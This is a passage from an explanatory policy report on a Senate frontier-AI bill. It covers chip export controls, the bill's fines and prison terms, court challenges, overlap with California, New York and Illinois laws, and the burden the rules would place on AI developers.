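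This would have given the government much more information than the bill's data-centre report, and earlier. The burden on companies also seems to have been fairly small. Commerce expected at most 15 companies to be above the thresholds and estimated a total burden of 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours each if there were 15. Large technology companies could easily manage that, though more companies would have passed the thresholds as chips improved.

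The proposal depended on Biden's order, and Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule before Trump revoked the order. The bill would have given reporting a firmer legal basis but required less information in the reports.

### Chip sales and remote access in late 2026

The US government restricts sales of AI chips, mainly through export licences. Since 2022, companies have needed a licence to sell certain advanced chips to China. In December 2025, Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026, the Commerce Department began to consider licences for the H200 and similar chips case by case.

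Commerce has been less decisive about the rest of the world. The Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system in January 2025, but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. In March 2026 Commerce withdrew a planned replacement, which Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026) traced to a promise of a "more streamlined framework". The draft would have required American approval to export AI chips anywhere in the world, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

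Licences haven't stopped smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Romney's customer rules would help investigators trace the first buyer, but a smuggler could lie about where the chips would be used and then resell them.

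Chinese developers can also use the chips without importing them. At the same hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that they were remotely using American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Export controls mostly apply to moving a chip, so renting time on one abroad generally needs no licence. But the Commerce Department warned in 2025 that cloud providers may need a licence if they know a customer is training a model for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

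Romney's rules would not do much about this either. Nvidia would have to check a Malaysian cloud company that bought its chips, but not that company's customers. The bill's definition of a cloud provider isn't limited to American firms, so the Malaysian company might have to check its own customers, but Commerce would struggle to enforce that in Malaysia.

Congress was close to tightening the controls in early December 2026. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that House and Senate leaders had agreed to add three measures to the annual defence bill:

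- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips in overseas data centres and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would have Commerce require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.
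- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips.

Senator Jim Banks had gotten the first measure into the Senate's version in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Scott's approval was the last the package needed, but as of 4 December Congress had not passed the final defence bill.

The measures address the movement of chips after a sale and their use from another country, both of which Romney's rules largely miss. Nvidia has also said it will require many cloud companies outside the United States to install software that can track its processors for government audits. Tracking could reveal that a shipment had disappeared from a warehouse in Malaysia, but it would not by itself identify a developer in Shanghai who was renting chips that were still there, so the cloud company would still need to know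 its customers.

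## Penalties, courts and the burden on developers

Section 9 of the U.S. Senate text sets out the penalties for everyone the bill covers, from AI developers to chip sellers. It creates one crime and one kind of fine, and lets the Attorney General go to court.

### The crime and the fine

| Breach | Prison | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Knowingly releasing a prohibited model | Up to 10 years | Up to $1 million a day |
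| Releasing a model without the test or the notice | None | Up to $1 million a day |
| Ignoring the red-teaming, cybersecurity or customer rules | None | Up to $1 million a day |
| Failing to report a very large data centre | None | Up to $1 million a day |

The Attorney General can also ask a federal court for "appropriate relief" against any of these breaches, most likely an order to stop.

To convict someone of the crime, prosecutors would probably have to prove that the person knew about the prohibition. In *Liparota v. United States* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a similarly worded food stamp law required proof that the defendant knew he was breaking the rules. Executives would struggle to claim ignorance, because the Under Secretary must notify the company, but an engineer who uploaded the files might not know about the prohibition. Under the general federal sentencing law, a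 court could fine a convicted company up to $500,000 or twice what it gained from the crime.

The bill says the Under Secretary "shall" impose a daily fine on anyone who fails to comply, whether or not they knew of the violation, though the Center for AI Policy described the fine as being for "known violations". A cloud company that forgot to record one customer's internet address would have to pay a fine, but the Under Secretary could set it at a dollar.

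The bill doesn't scale fines to the size of the company or the seriousness of the breach. The maximum fine is the same for a developer that forgot to provide an address as for one that skipped the weapons test. The Under Secretary could publish a policy on setting fines, but the bill doesn't require one.

### Two releases compared

Suppose Larkspur, the fictional company from the earlier example, releases its model Heron without notifying the Under Secretary and stays in breach for 90 days. The maximum fine is:

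90 days × $1 million a day = $90 million

If Larkspur also skipped the test, the Under Secretary might try to fine it separately for that. But nobody at Larkspur would go to prison, even if its directors broke the law on purpose, because the criminal offense applies only where there is a prohibition.

If Larkspur does send its notice but keeps Heron on sale for 90 days after the Under Secretary prohibits it, the maximum fine is again $90 million, and the people responsible could also get up to 10 years in prison.

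This gives a reckless company a reason not to submit a notice. Without one, there can be no review and no prohibition, so the company can't commit the crime. The drafters could have closed this gap by letting the Under Secretary open a review without a notice, or by making it a crime to knowingly release an untested model.

The Attorney General could partly fill the gap by asking a judge to order Heron off the market until Larkspur had tested it. A judge can jail people who defy such an order. The order would work for a chatbot on Larkspur's own servers, but not for weights that other people had already downloaded.

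### What $90 million means to a developer

Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. That is about $185 million a day, so $90 million is roughly half a day's revenue. It would have been about six days' revenue in the same quarter of 2025, when Anthropic's revenue was $1.4 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic says revenue surged 1,100% ahead of IPO* (2026).

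The same fine would be serious for a smaller company. The French developer Mistral had annual recurring revenue of more than $400 million in February 2026, according to 中财网's *Mistral AI估值飙至231亿美元 收入暴增20倍* (2026). The maximum fine for 90 days would be more than a fifth of that.

A fine of $1 million a day would be about 0.5% of Anthropic's revenue. If the Secretary of Commerce required the company to wait for a review of a new model that would raise its sales by more than 0.5%, paying the fine would cost less than waiting. The company would also have to consider its reputation and the Attorney General, but the fine alone would be a weak deterrent. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover for developers of general-purpose models, or about $2 billion for a company with revenue of $17 billion a quarter.

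### Going to court

The bill lets a developer appeal to the Secretary of Commerce but doesn't mention the courts. However, the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 usually lets someone harmed by a federal agency's final decision sue. A judge can overturn the decision if it is "arbitrary" or "capricious", goes beyond the agency's powers or skips a required procedure. The judge checks that officials considered the evidence and gave a sensible explanation, but doesn't decide afresh whether the model is dangerous.

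Larkspur could probably sue without first appealing to the Secretary. In *Darby v. Cisneros* (1993), the Supreme Court held that people suing under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 don't have to use an optional internal appeal first. The law behind CFIUS, which the sponsors gave as their model, offers companies much less recourse, because it shields the President's decision to block a deal from judicial review.

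A judge would probably defer to the Office on whether Heron could help someone make a nerve agent, especially if some of the evidence was classified. The judge would defer less on what the bill means. In June 2024 the Supreme Court ended *Chevron* deference, under which judges had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Institute for Law & AI's *What Might the End of Chevron Deference Mean for AI Governance?* explains that this makes agency actions easier to challenge and could discourage agencies from adopting controversial readings. This is a problem for the bill because many of its terms are unclear. An Under Secretary who demanded Heron's weights, or banned only their publication, would have to persuade a judge that the bill allowed it.

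The fines could also be challenged under *SEC v. Jarkesy*, another June 2024 decision, in which the Supreme Court held that people accused of securities fraud have a right to a jury trial when the government seeks civil penalties. The ruling may not extend to penalties for breaching a new duty, such as sending a notice, but Larkspur's lawyers would surely argue that it does. The bill doesn't even provide for a hearing before the Under Secretary issues a fine.

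A company that wanted to publish its weights might also claim a right to free speech. A federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It is less clear whether the First Amendment protects weights, which people cannot read the way they read code. The government would also have a strong interest in keeping weapons instructions from spreading.

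### Penalties in the states

California, New York and Illinois have since passed their own frontier AI laws. All three use the threshold of 10^26 operations, but they mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. California's law took effect in January 2026. New York opened a registration portal on 10 November, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026), and developers must register by 1 January 2027. The Illinois law takes effect the same day. Some of its duties, including an outside audit, start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

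| | The bill | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1 million a day | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who seeks or issues it | Under Secretary | State attorney general, in court | State attorney general | State attorney general, in court |
| Failing to file a disclosure statement | No such duty | No such duty | $1,000 a day, after a hearing | $1,000 a day, after a hearing |
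| Prison | Up to 10 years | None | None | None |

A developer that failed to publish its safety plan for 90 days would presumably commit one violation in California and owe at most $1 million. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, the amount also depends on the severity of the violation. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same rule.

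State legislators started with much larger fines. California cut its maximum from $10 million to $1 million, according to the State Assembly. New York's original law allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, ten times the present limits, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. CCIA, a technology trade group, had complained that New York's original penalties were much heavier than California's. The Romney bill's fines would probably have met similar resistance if the Commerce Committee had taken it up. The bill sets the same maximum fine for a late report as for releasing a dangerous model, though a large fine is easier to justify for the release.

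### Silence on state law

The bill has no clause overriding state law, so a developer would normally have to comply with both the bill and state law. A court could still strike down a state rule if nobody could obey both it and the federal law, or if it obstructs Congress's purpose. The three state laws would probably survive. Larkspur could publish a safety plan for California and send a notice to the Under Secretary without breaking either law.

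The states have tried to reduce the overlap. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that the California, New York and Illinois laws all let a developer follow an equivalent federal standard in place of certain state rules, if state officials approve that standard. In California and New York this applies only to incident reporting, which the Romney bill doesn't cover. Illinois goes further, but only if the federal standard requires equivalent outside audits, and the bill doesn't require them. Developers would therefore have gotten no relief from these provisions.

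The Romney bill's silence on overriding state laws does have an advantage, because those laws would have stayed in force while the Under Secretary took up to a year to issue the main federal rules. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warns, about a more recent federal proposal, that overriding state laws before the federal rules are ready could leave a period with neither.

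A conflict is more likely if states start to control releases themselves. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom proposed minimum safety standards, mandatory outside oversight and a state power to shut down AI systems in an emergency (Rubio-Licht, 2026, *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template*). If the Under Secretary had reviewed Heron and allowed its release, and California then ordered Larkspur to shut it down, Larkspur could argue that the state was obstructing a federal decision. Congress would have done better to settle that question in the bill.

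### The burden on new entrants

The bill states that new requirements should "not bar new entrants who will help drive innovation and discovery". This is a "sense of Congress", an opinion with no legal force, so a start-up couldn't use it to avoid a fine.

Few people have published criticism of the bill itself, probably because it was introduced with only two weeks left in that Congress and had no chance of passing. IBM had criticized the licensing in the 2024 framework, and MIRI had wanted the framework to cover more risks. Most arguments against the bill's approach come from people writing about AI regulation in general.

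*Rules for Robots*, from the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, warns against adopting solutions such as a federal AI agency or licences for advanced AI products before anyone understands the problem. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that lawmakers should start by requiring transparency, because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The bill's fixed threshold supports that argument. But transparency alone can't stop a company that publishes an excellent safety plan from releasing a model that helps people make weapons.

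The direct cost of approval seems manageable for companies that train a covered model from scratch, although a common objection to approval powers is that they favour incumbents, because large companies can spread the cost of lawyers and testers over far more sales. A training run of 10^26 operations takes 20,000 chips about 145 days, or roughly 70 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that is $140 million before salaries or failed experiments. A company that can raise this much can afford a few million dollars for testing.

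Delay would hurt a start-up more than an established developer. If the Secretary required companies to wait for a review, Anthropic could keep selling its older models, while a start-up with one product might have no income for three months.

Many newcomers would not be covered. The American start-up Reflection trained its open model Beam, which has 23 billion active parameters, on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to *海外开源模型重新提速* (褚, 2026). By the rule of thumb given earlier, that took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. Reflection then used 10,500 Nvidia chips for four weeks of reinforcement learning, which might have added 2 × 10^25. The total would still be about a quarter of the bill's threshold.

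The worst burden would fall on small companies that fine-tune someone else's covered model, because the bill treats them as developers too. The three states limit their heaviest duties to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, likewise argue that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models. But small companies can also build risky models, as CCIA pointed out in California. A revenue test that spares an insurance firm with a fine-tuned chatbot would also spare a small laboratory with a dangerous model.

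The burden could also spread to more developers over time, because only Congress could change the threshold. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), critics of SB 1047, a California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, said a fixed compute threshold could eventually capture routine AI development.

### Open release and the American lead

Chinese models accounted for about 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the past year, a larger share than American models, according to 褚. If American companies had to wait three months to publish a covered model, more users might choose Chinese models that the bill didn't cover. That drawback has to be weighed against the fact that nobody can take back published weights.

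The United States also could not easily punish a Chinese company that broke the rules. The Under Secretary could fine it $1 million a day, but a company with no offices or money in the United States could ignore the fine, and its executives could avoid prison by staying out of the country. In practice, the penalties would mostly threaten American companies and foreign ones with substantial business in the United States.

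The sponsors thought safety and competitiveness were compatible. FedScoop quoted Romney as saying the bill would "preserve America's competitive edge in AI" while ensuring that the most advanced models didn't pose unchecked risks. The Center for AI Policy went further, promising "a great deal of security at little or no cost to innovation". It pointed to the presumption of approval and the 90-day deadline, though both are less firm in the bill's text than they sound. MacKenzie quoted a more modest claim from Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, that the bill gave the next Congress a bipartisan "launchpad".

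A delay in release would probably hurt American companies' sales more than their technical progress. During a review, Larkspur could keep using Heron internally and start training its successor. But sales help pay for the next training run, so a long enough delay would slow research too.

California's AI transparency law offers some evidence on the burden of regulation. Anthropic supported the law, and the company's revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026, mostly while the law was in force. The transparency rules evidently did not stop a leading developer from growing, but California doesn't make anyone wait for a review, so this is little evidence of how much a 90-day delay would burden developers.
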